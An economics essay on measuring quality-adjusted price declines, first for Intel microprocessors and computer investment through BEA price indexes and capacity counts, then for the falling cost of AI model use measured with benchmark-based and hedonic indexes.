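After 2004 the official price index fell much more slowly, and economists disagree about how much of that slowdown was real. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) estimate that quality-adjusted prices of Intel's desktop processors fell 42 percent a year between 2009 and 2013, compared with 6 percent in the official index. The working-paper version gives 43 and 8 percent for 2008–13. Over four years, a 42 percent annual decline reduces the price of a given level of performance by about 89 percent, while a 6 percent decline reduces it by about 22 percent.

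The official index appears to have been a matched-model index based on Intel's list prices, since Byrne and colleagues could reproduce it almost exactly that way. Such an index worked as long as Intel cut the prices of its old chips when better ones came out. Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch. It did the same for about 60 percent of those launched between 2004 and 2009, and about 20 percent of those launched between 2010 and 2012. Because most list prices no longer changed, the index could fall only slowly.

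Nobody outside Intel knows why the list prices stopped falling. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older chips. It may also have kept cutting prices privately, so that the published list no longer showed what large customers paid. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel's rebates to the computer maker Dell totaled $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007. Flamm doubted that private discounts were the explanation, because he found no clear break after 2006 in the relation between list prices and prices at an online retailer. But a retailer's prices are weak evidence of the terms Dell could get.

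Byrne and colleagues' remedy works under either explanation. They ran hedonic regressions on each pair of adjacent years, using only prices from each chip's first four quarters on the market. During that period, the list price is less likely to hide a growing discount, and people are more likely to be buying the chip. To hold quality constant, they used scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose tests time a processor on tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. They also tried technical characteristics, including clock speed, the number of cores (separate processing units on one chip) and built-in memory.

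| Index for microprocessors (fall per year, percent) | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | 48 | 26 | 6 |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, first-year prices | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | 40 | 42 | 27 |
| Hedonic, characteristics, first-year prices | 41 | 18 | 14 |
| Hedonic, characteristics, all prices | 41 | 25 | 12 |

The choice of index hardly mattered until 2004. After that, Intel's pricing explains why the official index flattened, but only part of the gap between the indexes. The regressions on chip characteristics also use first-year prices, yet they show prices falling only 14 percent a year in 2009–13. The rest of the gap depends on how one measures chip quality.

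Clock speed stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips ran too hot, so Intel improved performance by redesigning its chips and putting several cores on each. SPEC scores for new desktop chips still rose by 29 percent a year between 2004 and 2013, on the version of the test that gives more credit for multiple cores. But the regression on characteristics implies that quality did not improve after 2010. Byrne and colleagues find that implausible, which seems right.

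Their own estimate of 42 percent also has weaknesses. Almost half of the total fall, in log points, comes from one pair of years, 2010 and 2011, when the estimated price drops by 64 percent. By 2012–13 the yearly fall slows to 22 percent. The estimated effect of speed on price is also very large. In 2009–13 a chip with a 10 percent higher score sold for roughly 28 percent more, so every gain in performance counts as a much larger fall in price.

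Simply dividing price by performance gives a slower decline, about 31 percent a year. The average list price of the new chips that Byrne and colleagues could match to SPEC scores fell 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013. With the 29 percent annual growth in performance, the price of a unit of performance each year was 0.89 ÷ 1.29, or about 0.69, of the year before. The periods do not match exactly, so this is only a rough check. But it may be more useful to someone who wants to know how much computing a dollar buys, rather than how highly buyers value the fastest chips.

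Flamm rejects the finding that prices fell as fast as before, calling it "most likely an artifact of omitted variables". He built his own hedonic index from Intel's price lists between 1996 and 2014, using a long list of chip characteristics, and found that price declines slowed markedly from 2010. He argues that a performance score captures at most what buyers want, but a chip's price also depends on what it costs to make, which can differ between chips with equal scores. If the costly features become more common over time, a regression that leaves them out will attribute their effect to something else.

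He illustrates this with an invented market in which the price of a chip with given features falls by exactly $10 between two periods. All chips also run 500 points faster in the second period, which adds $2,000 to the average price. A regression that includes the relevant features correctly estimates the $10 fall. One that includes only speed and the period estimates that each point of speed adds $4.13 to the price, which is slightly too much. It therefore attributes a $2,065 increase to the extra 500 points, $65 more than the true amount, and adds that $65 to the estimated price fall. The result is an estimated fall of $75, more than seven times the true one.

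The example proves that the error can happen, but not that it was large for Intel. The average chip in Flamm's market costs about $8,600, so $10 and $75 are both less than 1 percent of that price.

There is a better reason to suspect something similar in the real data. Byrne and colleagues had SPEC scores for only about half of Intel's desktop chips. The average launch price of chips with scores fell from $511 in 2000–04 to $210 in 2010–13, while the average for those without scores fell only from $198 to $170. The tested chips had evidently shifted from expensive models towards ordinary ones. If the expensive models sold at a premium for anything besides their scores, the regression would count the loss of that premium as a price fall. Byrne and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by comparing matched-model indexes for the two groups, which fell at similar rates, but a matched-model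 index leaves out the pricing of new chips, where the bias would be.

Price declines for other chips did slow. The Bank of Japan's price index for memory chips, which Flamm converts to dollars, fell 29 percent a year between early 2005 and late 2011 and 14 percent a year over the following five years. The quality-adjusted prices that chip designers paid contract manufacturers for finished wafers fell 16 percent in 2005 and 8 percent in 2010. The industry had last moved to larger wafers around 2002, and Flamm dates the end of the two-year manufacturing cycle to 2014.

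The official estimate of a 6 percent annual decline is almost certainly too low, since the list prices of new chips with SPEC scores were falling faster than that even without adjusting for quality. The claim that price declines had not slowed rests on one set of regressions and one exceptional year. A fall of 20 to 30 percent a year for Intel's processors in 2009–13 would fit most of the evidence, though neither side proposes that figure. BLS stopped publishing the official index in April 2015, apparently to protect confidential data, so there is no later official series for comparison.

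### Whether better performance should count in full

All the hedonic indexes so far are based on the assumption that a more powerful computer gives its buyer more benefit. Feenstra and Knittel doubt that the buyer gets that benefit straight away. Computers last for years and buyers expect software to become more demanding, so they pay now for power that only later programs will use. A hedonic regression counts that power in full at the time of purchase, so the index falls too fast.

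Landefeld and Grimm, writing for BEA, had already defended the official index against the general charge that it exaggerated the fall in prices. Their main evidence was that a careful conventional index fell about as fast. For desktops in 1994–98, the matched-model and hedonic indexes of Aizcorbe and colleagues both fell about 31 percent a year, and BEA's index for PCs fell 32.5 percent. They also cited Berndt and Rappaport, who allowed the value of each characteristic to change from year to year and found that prices fell 39.8 percent a year in 1995–99, faster than the 33.3 percent in BEA's index.

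This agreement is good evidence that the regressions themselves do not create the price fall, but it does not settle the question about software. When new programs make a two-year-old PC less useful, its price drops. A matched-model index records that drop as cheaper computing, although the PC no longer does the same job for its owner. Both kinds of index would then overstate the gain to users, even if they agreed perfectly.

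Whether a price index needs correcting for more demanding software depends on what the index is for. An estimate of how much more useful work people could do needs the correction, but an estimate of the processing power and memory they bought does not, because they received the hardware even if software used it inefficiently. Spare capacity distorts the measured rate of price decline only if its share of the machine changes. For example, if buyers always pay for twice the memory they currently need, the memory they buy and the memory they use grow at the same rate.

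Edward Denison, an economist known for his work on the sources of economic growth, objected to BEA's index on a more basic level because he did not think the accounts should treat greater performance as greater output at all. In his view, a new machine represents more capital than an old one only to the extent that it costs more to produce.

BLS has long used a version of this standard, and Holdway explains why it fails for chips. He imagines a manufacturer that gets six working chips from a $1,000 wafer, at $167 each. A new process raises the cost of a wafer to $1,500 but yields 26 chips, at $58 each, and they run at 133 megahertz instead of 100. Judged by production cost, the faster chip would count as lower quality. Industry analysts estimated that Intel's actual cost of making a Pentium fell from $111 with the original process to $40 two generations of equipment later.

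A strict cost standard would instead require an estimate of what the new chip would have cost under the old process. Holdway thinks this is the right standard in principle for a producer price index, but manufacturers can rarely supply the estimate, and none exists for a chip that the old process could not have made. Landefeld and Grimm also point out that a price index based on input costs has the built-in assumption that productivity hardly grows. BEA used such indexes for the software that firms wrote for themselves, and these indexes could not have shown software becoming cheaper to produce even if it had.

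Denison's rule may still be suitable for measuring how much a society has set aside for investment, but it cannot measure how much computing people received. Under that rule, an industry that made its machines a thousand times faster at no extra cost would not be counted as delivering any more.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus measured the cost of performing a standard set of computations, from calculation by hand to modern machines, without estimating how buyers valued memory, disks or other features. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since calculation by hand, depending on the standard he used, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. Prices based on performance also fell much faster than those in the official statistics.

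The two series differ partly because Nordhaus's tracks the price of a computation, while BEA's tracks the price of a whole computer of constant quality. A PC includes a screen, a case and a power supply, which improve more slowly than its processor, so the price of a whole computer falls more slowly than the price of a computation. Nordhaus's series is therefore better suited to counting computations, and BEA's to valuing the machines that businesses and households bought.

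## Turning computer revenue into the volume of computing delivered

American businesses spent slightly less on computers in 2010 than in 2000, yet they received almost three times as much computing according to the official price index. Readers can reproduce this result with two annual series from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. *Private fixed investment* records what businesses paid for computers and peripheral equipment in each year's dollars. *Private fixed investment, chained price index* tracks the prices of those purchases, with 2017 set at 100.

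### Business purchases from 1978 to 2010

Spending rose 8.74-fold, from $7.56 billion in 1978 to $66.11 billion in 1995, while the price index fell from 12,993 to 1,065, so the same amount of computing became 12.2 times cheaper. The volume of computing therefore grew 8.74 × 12.2, or about 107-fold. The same steps give the other rows.

| Period | Revenue | Times cheaper | Volume | Revenue growth per year (percent) | Volume growth per year (percent) |
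|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–95 | × 8.7 | 12.2 | × 107 | 13.6 | 31.6 |
| 1995–2000 | × 1.56 | 3.4 | × 5.2 | 9.3 | 39.3 |
| 2000–10 | × 0.97 | 2.9 | × 2.8 | −0.4 | 10.9 |

Revenue understated the growth of volume by the same factor that prices fell, which was 12.2 in the first period, 3.4 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Over all 32 years, spending rose 13-fold and volume almost 1,600-fold.

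Revenue was also a bad guide to when volume growth sped up. In the late 1990s, as the computer boom reached its peak, revenue growth slowed from 13.6 to 9.3 percent a year, while volume growth rose from 32 to 39 percent because prices were falling faster.

BEA's own volume series, *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*, rises 107-fold, 5.2-fold and 2.8-fold over the three periods. These figures confirm the arithmetic but are not an independent check on the price index, because BEA deflates the same spending with the same prices.

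The revenue and the deflator must cover the same purchases. BEA's *Gross domestic product* series for final sales of computers, an apparent alternative, moves quite differently. In dollars it rose 6.4-fold in 1978–95 and 1.47-fold in 1995–2000, then fell 27 percent by 2010. Deflated by its own price index, it grew 91-fold, 6.5-fold and 3.3-fold over the same three periods. Final sales measure computers' contribution to American output, so they include purchases by households, governments and foreigners but subtract imports, which DBnomics' *Final Sales of Domestic Computers* lists as a separate component.

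Final sales of computers subtract imports, which is a serious flaw in a measure of how much computing Americans bought. In 2025 business investment in computers and peripherals rose 51 percent. Final sales rose only about 0.5 percent, averaged over the quarters in BEA's quarterly *Gross domestic product* figures, presumably because most of the extra machines came from abroad.

Official price indexes for computers differ, so using the wrong one also causes errors. Business investment in computers rose 1,600-fold in volume between 1978 and 2010 when deflated with its own index. The index for final sales would make that rise almost 3,800-fold. The index in BEA's *Gross domestic purchases* tables, which covers domestic and imported computers bought by Americans, would make it about 2,400-fold.

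### Counts that use no price index

A physical count of computing capacity is a more independent check. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, describe how they multiplied the number of devices of each kind by the performance per device and summed the results. They drew on more than 1,100 sources and measured performance in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Their general-purpose computers include PCs, servers, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators.

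According to the first results, published in *Science* a year earlier and copied to a mailing list by Leitl (2011), world computing capacity was 300 million MIPS in 1986, 4.4 billion in 1993, 290 billion in 2000 and 6.4 trillion in 2007.

| Period | World computing capacity | Volume bought by US businesses | Revenue from US businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–93 | × 15 | × 3.3 | × 1.4 |
| 1993–2000 | × 66 | × 9.8 | × 2.2 |
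| 2000–07 | × 22 | × 2.2 | × 0.9 |
| 1986–2007 | × 21,000 | × 72 | × 2.9 |

Physical capacity and deflated volume both grew far faster than revenue, and both grew fastest between 1993 and 2000. But capacity grew 61 percent a year and volume 23 percent, a gap that compounds to a 300-fold difference over 21 years.

The capacity figures for the early years are probably not wildly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Calculating the Revolution* cites an industry almanac's finding that the power of the world's computers, also measured in MIPS, rose eleven-fold in six years. That is 49 percent a year, compared with 47 percent in Hilbert and López's figures for 1986–93.

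Several differences between the two measures explain little of the gap in their growth. Hilbert and López count every machine in use, while BEA counts a single year's purchases, but both totals grow at the same rate if purchases grow steadily and machines last equally long. Hilbert and López also include a wider range of devices, but leaving out calculators in 1986, and game consoles and phones in 2007, raises the growth in capacity to about 25,000-fold. Computers spread faster in some other countries than in the United States, but even if world spending had grown five times as much as American business spending, a 60-fold difference would remain.

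Idle machines don't explain it either. Hilbert and López estimate that people used their computers only 6 to 9 percent of the time, weighted by capacity. Since that share stayed within a narrow range, capacity in use must have grown at nearly the same rate as installed capacity.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each measure counts as a quantity. A time-dummy regression subtracts β times the growth of speed from the change in average price, so deflating revenue per machine leaves

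growth of volume per machine = β × growth of speed

with both growth rates in log points. If β is 0.5, a computer that is 100 times as fast counts as 10 old computers, because buyers have never paid 100 times as much for one. A count of MIPS treats it as 100. BEA's index is not a single regression of this kind, but it values improvements in a similar way, and it also covers slower-improving parts such as screens and printers.

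The price of an instruction must therefore have fallen much faster than the price of a computer. The capacity figures imply that it fell about 35 percent a year if world spending grew as fast as American business spending, or 29 percent a year if world spending grew five times as much over the period. BEA's price index for business purchases of computers fell only 14 percent a year. Nordhaus found a gap in the same direction.

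Slowly improving parts may not fully explain the gap between official volume and computing capacity after 2000. The world's digital storage grew about 20-fold between 2000 and 2007, by the percentages in the *Science* paper. Perhaps a factor of two came from better compression, which lets the same disk hold more. Allowing for that, storage and processing power both grew around tenfold or more, while official volume grew 2.2-fold. Faster growth outside the United States must explain part of the difference, but the official index may also have missed some improvement in quality.

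MIPS are an imperfect measure too, since one processor may do more work per instruction than another. Hilbert and López chose the unit because statistics on it existed, and they consider their computing figures less solid than those for storage and communication. Their computing figures also cover only hardware, so if a better program does the same job with half the instructions, users get more done but the measured capacity does not change.

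Transistor production also suggests that official volume figures miss some of the growth in computing. Fourmilab (2015), citing *IEEE Spectrum*, puts world output in 2014 at 250 billion billion transistors and says annual output was growing exponentially. By contrast, BEA's volume of business computer purchases fell about 1 percent between 2012 and 2016. The comparison is loose, because transistors also go into memory chips, phones and cars, and one year's count cannot give a growth rate. Still, the flat official series is weak evidence that computing as a whole had stopped growing.

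### More computers or more powerful ones

Early on, much of the growth in capacity came from computers spreading to new owners. By 1986 people were using over 30 million PCs, according to ITBusiness.ca. In 1993 the world had 27 computers per 1,000 people, or about 150 million machines, according to the Los Angeles Times figures. The number of computers grew fivefold while capacity grew 15-fold, so capacity per machine roughly tripled. This split is rough because the two counts come from different compilers and because calculators made up 41 percent of the 1986 capacity.

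The average also doesn't show how unevenly computers had spread. In 1993, Spain had 50 computers per 1,000 people, Mexico 13, Brazil 6, and India and China one each. World computing capacity could have kept growing for years through upgrades in rich countries alone.

By the late 1990s, more powerful machines added more to the volume of computing than additional machines did, at least for American business. Landefeld and Grimm combine figures for desktops and portables to estimate that the average price of a PC fell 7.7 percent a year between 1995 and 1999. Over the same period, BEA's quality-adjusted price index fell 33.3 percent a year. Dividing 0.923 by 0.667 gives 1.38, so the average PC contained 38 percent more computing each year, and one bought in 1999 counted as about 3.7 PCs from 1995.

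Business spending on all computers and peripherals rose 1.47-fold over those four years. If spending on PCs grew at the same rate, the number bought roughly doubled and the volume of computing rose 7.4-fold. About two thirds of the growth in volume, in log points, came from more power per machine. Even the doubling overstates how far PCs spread, because many of the new ones replaced old ones.

Some of the extra computing power may have sat unused until software could use it. Feenstra and Knittel estimate that an index built with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' hedonic methods therefore overstated the fall in computer prices before 2000.

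A type of computer can also spread widely while supplying a small share of computing capacity. In 2007 the world had 3.4 billion mobile phones, but phones and handheld organisers supplied only 6 percent of general-purpose computing capacity, compared with 25 percent for game consoles and 66 percent for PCs. A series weighted by computing power would barely have shown that the phone was becoming the most widely owned computer.

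A count of PCs sold would not measure the spread of computing. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Diffusion of Personal Computing Devices, 1977-2025*, world sales peaked at 352.7 million in 2012 and were a little over 270 million in 2025. PC sales can fall while more people compute, if people use other devices and keep their PCs for longer.

New uses are even harder to find in computer sales, because many of them run on chips inside other products. Hilbert and López made a partial count of signal processors in CD players and modems, microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, and graphics processors. The capacity of these specialised chips grew 86 percent a year from 1986 to 2007. Over the same period, general-purpose computers' share of the combined capacity fell from 41 percent to 3 percent, and by 2007 graphics processors had most of the rest.

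### When a lower price raises revenue

Whether revenue rises when a product gets cheaper depends on how much more of it people buy. Economists express this as the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage rise in quantity when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, quantity is proportional to price raised to the power −ε. Multiplying by price gives revenue, which is then proportional to price raised to the power 1 − ε. In log points,

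growth of revenue = (ε − 1) × fall in price

A 25 percent price fall is 0.288 log points. With an elasticity of 1.5, revenue grows by half of that, 0.144 log points, or about 15 percent. With an elasticity of 1, revenue does not change, because customers buy just enough more to offset the lower price. With an elasticity of 0.8, revenue shrinks by about 6 percent, even though customers buy 26 percent more.

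Bayoumi and Haacker (2002), in *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT*, estimated the elasticity for computer hardware from spending in 41 countries between 1992 and 1999. Their regression relates the volume bought per person to real income and the price of computers relative to other goods, and allows for differences between countries and between years. The estimated elasticity was 1.3 for hardware and 0.9 for telecommunications equipment. At these values, a 25 percent price fall would raise revenue from hardware by about 9 percent and lower revenue from telecommunications equipment by about 3 percent.

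The hardware figure is fairly uncertain. It falls to 1.13 with a smaller group of 18 countries, while national accounts data for the United States and France give 1.49 to 1.79. Bayoumi and Haacker chose 1.3 as a reasonable value within this range.

Their price data are another reason for doubt, because they had no separate quality-adjusted prices for most countries and instead adjusted American price indexes for exchange rates. The regression also controls for year, which removes the fall in price that all countries shared. The remaining variation in price comes mostly from exchange rates and inflation in other goods. The estimate therefore shows how buyers respond when a weak currency makes computers more expensive, which may differ from how they respond when technology makes computers cheaper over a decade.

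Elasticities for individual PC models are unsuitable here. *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry* measures how demand for particular PCs responds to price, using hedonic coefficients to judge how similar the models are. A maker that cuts the price of one model takes customers from its rivals, so these elasticities are normally much larger than the elasticity for computers as a whole.

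The BEA series gives a rough idea of how well a constant elasticity of 1.3 works.

| Period | Fall in price per year (percent) | Revenue growth implied by ε = 1.3 (percent) | Actual revenue growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–95 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| 1995–2000 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 2000–10 | 10.2 | 3.3 | −0.4 |

The simple formula leaves out inflation and income. At an elasticity of 1.3, general inflation of 4 percent a year adds about 5 percent a year to computer spending, because computers get cheaper relative to everything else. Bayoumi and Haacker also found that a 1 percent rise in real income raised demand for information technology by 1.2 to 1.8 percent. These effects could account for much of the extra growth before 1995.

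Inflation and rising incomes were still pushing spending up after 2000, which makes the result for those years harder to explain. Demand may have become less sensitive to price once most offices had computers, or the collapse of the technology boom and the recession of 2008–09 may have held spending down. The totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Either way, an elasticity estimated in the 1990s would have been a poor basis for forecasting computer revenue in the next decade.

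Revenue also leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. Someone who would have paid $2,000 for a computer and now pays $1,200 is $800 better off, while the seller's revenue is lower. Bayoumi and Haacker used their estimated demand curves to add up these gains, and found that the fall in U.S. prices of computers, software and communications equipment between 1992 and 1999 was worth about 4 percent of GDP.

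### Fixed weights and chained dollars

Adding computers to other goods creates further problems. A measure of total volume has to weight each product by some year's prices, and the choice of year matters a great deal when one price is falling rapidly. Suppose an economy buys only computers and one other good.

| | Price in year 1 | Quantity in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Quantity in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
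| Computers | $1.00 | 10 | $0.25 | 60 |
| Other good | $1.00 | 90 | $1.00 | 99 |

At year 1 prices, total output rises from $100 to $159, or 59 percent. At year 2 prices, it rises from $92.50 to $114, or 23 percent. The first figure is higher because it values the 50 extra computers at the higher year 1 price. Economists call the first calculation a Laspeyres index and the second a Paasche index.

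A Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two results, here the square root of 1.59 × 1.23, or a rise of 40 percent. BEA's chain weighting applies this index to each pair of adjacent years. Prices change much less in one year than in twenty, so the two calculations give similar results.

With fixed weights, the exaggeration grows as the base year gets further away. American businesses paid $99.6 billion for computers and peripherals in 2010. At 1978 prices, the same equipment would have cost about $11.9 trillion. Any total calculated at 1978 prices would consist largely of computers, and its growth rate would mostly reflect theirs.

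One drawback of chain weighting is that the resulting "chained dollars" for individual products do not sum to the total. In the example, total output in year 2 is $140 in chained year 1 dollars, but the separate amounts, $60 for computers and $99 for the other good, sum to $159. The two figures differ because the total uses prices from both years, while each product on its own has only one price change to remove.

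For the same reason, chained dollars give meaningless shares. Dividing $60 by $140 suggests that computers made up 43 percent of purchases in year 2, although buyers spent $15 out of $114 on them, or 13 percent. Computers' share of the economy can be calculated by dividing one nominal figure by another, and the quantity index shows how fast computing grew. The quantity index also goes back to 1959, whereas BEA's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Equipment* series provides chained-dollar figures for computers only from 2007.

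### Deflators that do not fit the revenue

A computer company's revenue often includes software, repairs and consulting, whose prices did not fall the way hardware prices did. Suppose a firm's software revenue rose 50 percent between 1995 and 2000 while its software prices stayed level, so that its volume also rose 50 percent. Deflating that revenue with BEA's computer price index would wrongly show a fivefold rise in volume.

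The official software index is a weak substitute because BEA adjusted only the packaged software component for quality, and even that component fell more slowly than the computer index. The rest relied wholly or partly on production costs, so Landefeld and Grimm expected software to add about as much to real growth as to growth in current dollars.

The hardware price index may have become less reliable. Postrel's *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* reports that imports grew from less than 40 percent of new PC sales in 2008 to about 90 percent. Import prices are harder to adjust for quality because the data often lack product details. Many are also prices that one branch of a company charges another, and these may depend on taxes as much as on the market.

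If the official price index understates how fast computer prices fell, it could also greatly understate growth in volume. Between 2010 and 2017, business spending on computers and peripherals rose 6 percent and the official index fell 8 percent, which implies that volume grew 15 percent. If prices had actually fallen 10 percent a year, volume would have grown to 2.2 times its 2010 level. That rate is the low end of the range Flamm reports for desktops and laptops in most of the years before he wrote.

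In the official figures, adjusting computer revenue for price changes now barely alters its growth rate. BEA's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* series shows the volume of business computer purchases rising 49.1 percent in 2025, slightly less than the 51 percent rise in spending. In the first quarter of 2026, BEA's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers (chain-type price index)* rose at an annual rate of 13.9 percent.

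## How fast AI is becoming cheaper

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 7 percent a year to 900-fold a year. Much of that spread comes from researchers measuring different prices. Suppose an AI company sells one model in year 1 and adds two more in year 2, and all three are scored on the same test.

| Model | On sale | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Score |
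|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both years | $10 | 1,000 | $0.010 | 70 percent |
| B | Year 2 | $2 | 2,000 | $0.004 | 70 percent |
| C | Year 2 | $10 | 10,000 | $0.100 | 90 percent |

A matched-model index follows only model A, whose price has not changed, so it shows no fall. The price per token of a 70 percent score drops from $10 to $2, or 80 percent. The cost per question at the same score drops only 60 percent, because B needs twice as many tokens as A. A customer who always uses the best model now pays ten times as much per question. All four results are correct, but using each as a deflator would give very different volumes.

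### The cheapest way to reach a given score

The fastest published rates of decline are for fixed-score cost, the lowest cost at which any available AI model reaches a given benchmark score. An analyst calculates what each model costs to run and records the cheapest one that reaches that score at each date.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter. After four quarters, about 8 percent of the original cost remains (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08), so the same score becomes about 13 times cheaper each year.

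The rate of price decline differs by subject and, even more, by how long ago a model first reached the score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, their summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026) give annual price declines of 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model has only just reached it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

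Roodman and Bye's best-known example comes from the fast early phase. At the end of January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. They put the fall at 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, six times the average rate across their benchmarks.

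Costs can also stay nearly flat for a long time. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's costs for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. An analyst who measured the trend in spring 2026 would have found almost no decline.

Roodman and Bye also find that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing did and 54 times as fast as electricity did. These ratios make sense only in log points, since dividing 13 by 54 would mean that electricity became more expensive. A 13-fold fall is 2.56 log points, and a sixth of that is 0.43, which means computing became 35 percent cheaper each year. Hilbert and López's capacity figures imply a similar fall in the price of an instruction. TechSpot adds that the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity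 series in 1973.

An earlier analysis by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI gives the widest range of estimates. They also held a score fixed but measured the price per token, and found that it fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The record-low prices in their data date from November 2021 to February 2025.

These rates depend heavily on the prices of a few models. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored at least as high and cost $0.12. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because it fits a trend line through all the record-low prices instead of comparing the first with the last.

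The 900-fold rate appears to come from GPT-4o's score on the same exam. The lowest price for that score fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $6.00, then $2.19, then $0.12 in December. Four prices over seven months are a weak basis for a yearly rate, and Epoch AI itself doubts that the fastest declines will continue. Phi 4 is also the last and cheapest model in nine of the 21 series. If it does better on tests than in ordinary use, all nine rates are too high.

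Gundlach and colleagues estimated their five- to tenfold fall with a regression instead of a threshold. They multiplied each model's token prices by the tokens it used on a benchmark, then related the logarithm of that cost to the score and the date. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For a given score, cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics competition test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, it fell 4.7-fold, but there were so few models that the 90 percent interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

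They offer three reasons for finding slower price falls than Cottier and colleagues did. They counted the tokens each model used, and newer models use more per question. Their data start in April 2024, after a first phase in which prices may have fallen unusually fast. And they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single cheap model affects their results less.

Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall per year is closer to these results than it looks. In natural logs it is 2.56 a year, compared with 1.6 to 2.3 for falls of five- to tenfold, and the two studies cover different months. Both studies also find faster falls for more difficult tasks. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The cost of a newly reached ability should therefore fall much faster than the cost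 of one that models have had for years.

### Indexes for the whole market

Fixed-score cost measures the cost of using the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. Customers spend on many models, most of which are not the cheapest at any score, so deflating an industry's revenue requires a price index that covers them all.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index for text and code models sold through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. It uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the paper's main hedonic index fell about 40 percent a year (0.51 log points), with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent (0.11 to 0.89 log points). A matched-model index of the same market fell 7 percent a year (0.07 log points).

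A hedonic index needs a measure of quality, and no benchmark covers every model. Zhu therefore estimates a single number for each model's capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks:

logit(score) = *a* × (capability − *d*) + error

Here logit(score) is the natural logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score), *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fixes the scale by setting *a* to 1 and *d* to 0 for GPQA Diamond. A model with a capability of 0 should then score 50 percent on that exam, and one with a capability of 1.1 should score 75 percent. Models tested on several benchmarks link the other benchmarks to this scale, so Zhu can compare two models that were never given the same test. Ten "anchor" benchmarks, which have scores for models from both before and after July 2024, connect the older generation to the newer one.

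The rest of the method is the time-dummy regression that economists use for computers, with capability in place of speed and memory. Zhu runs it on overlapping 13-month windows because the premium for a more capable model shrank over time. As before, the change in the index is the change in the average log price minus the value of the improvement in quality. The average posted price rose 0.07 log points a year. The average capability of the models on sale rose 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, which was worth 0.58 log points a year at the going premium. The index changed by 0.07 − 0.58, or −0.51 log points a year.

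New models account for the whole decline. In September 2025 the index fell 0.23 log points, mostly because GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini entered the data. It fell 0.15 in February, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini appeared, and 0.10 in May, with GPT-4.1 nano and mini. In each of those months, models already on sale moved the index by 0.002 or less. AI developers price much as Intel did after 2004, when it stopped cutting the list prices of old chips. As with Intel's chips, a matched-model index therefore misses most of the price fall.

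The decline comes in steps, with half of it occurring in two months, so the measured rate depends on the dates chosen. Starting the calculation one month later, after the February step, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, although the interval of −0.19 to +0.28 log points is consistent with a moderate fall or rise. Extending the 40 percent rate to later years would be a guess.

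AI becomes 1.7 times cheaper in a year at Zhu's rate and 13 times cheaper at Epoch AI's. Following the cheapest models instead of the whole market explains little of the difference. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell 0.46 log points a year (37 percent). Above the 75th percentile, it fell 0.84 (57 percent). But 14 models had already passed the first threshold at the start and seven had passed the second, so these figures miss the steep fall in price just after a model first reaches a level of capability. They are also prices per token, while Epoch AI's costs also fall when a new model needs fewer tokens for the same question.

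Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find a faster fall for the market as a whole. Their data cover February 2024 to October 2026 and come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between models. Their hedonic regression weights models by tokens sold and holds constant each model's capability, speed and context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), as well as whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are openly available. The index fell 71 percent a year, or 1.24 log points, making AI 3.4 times cheaper each year.

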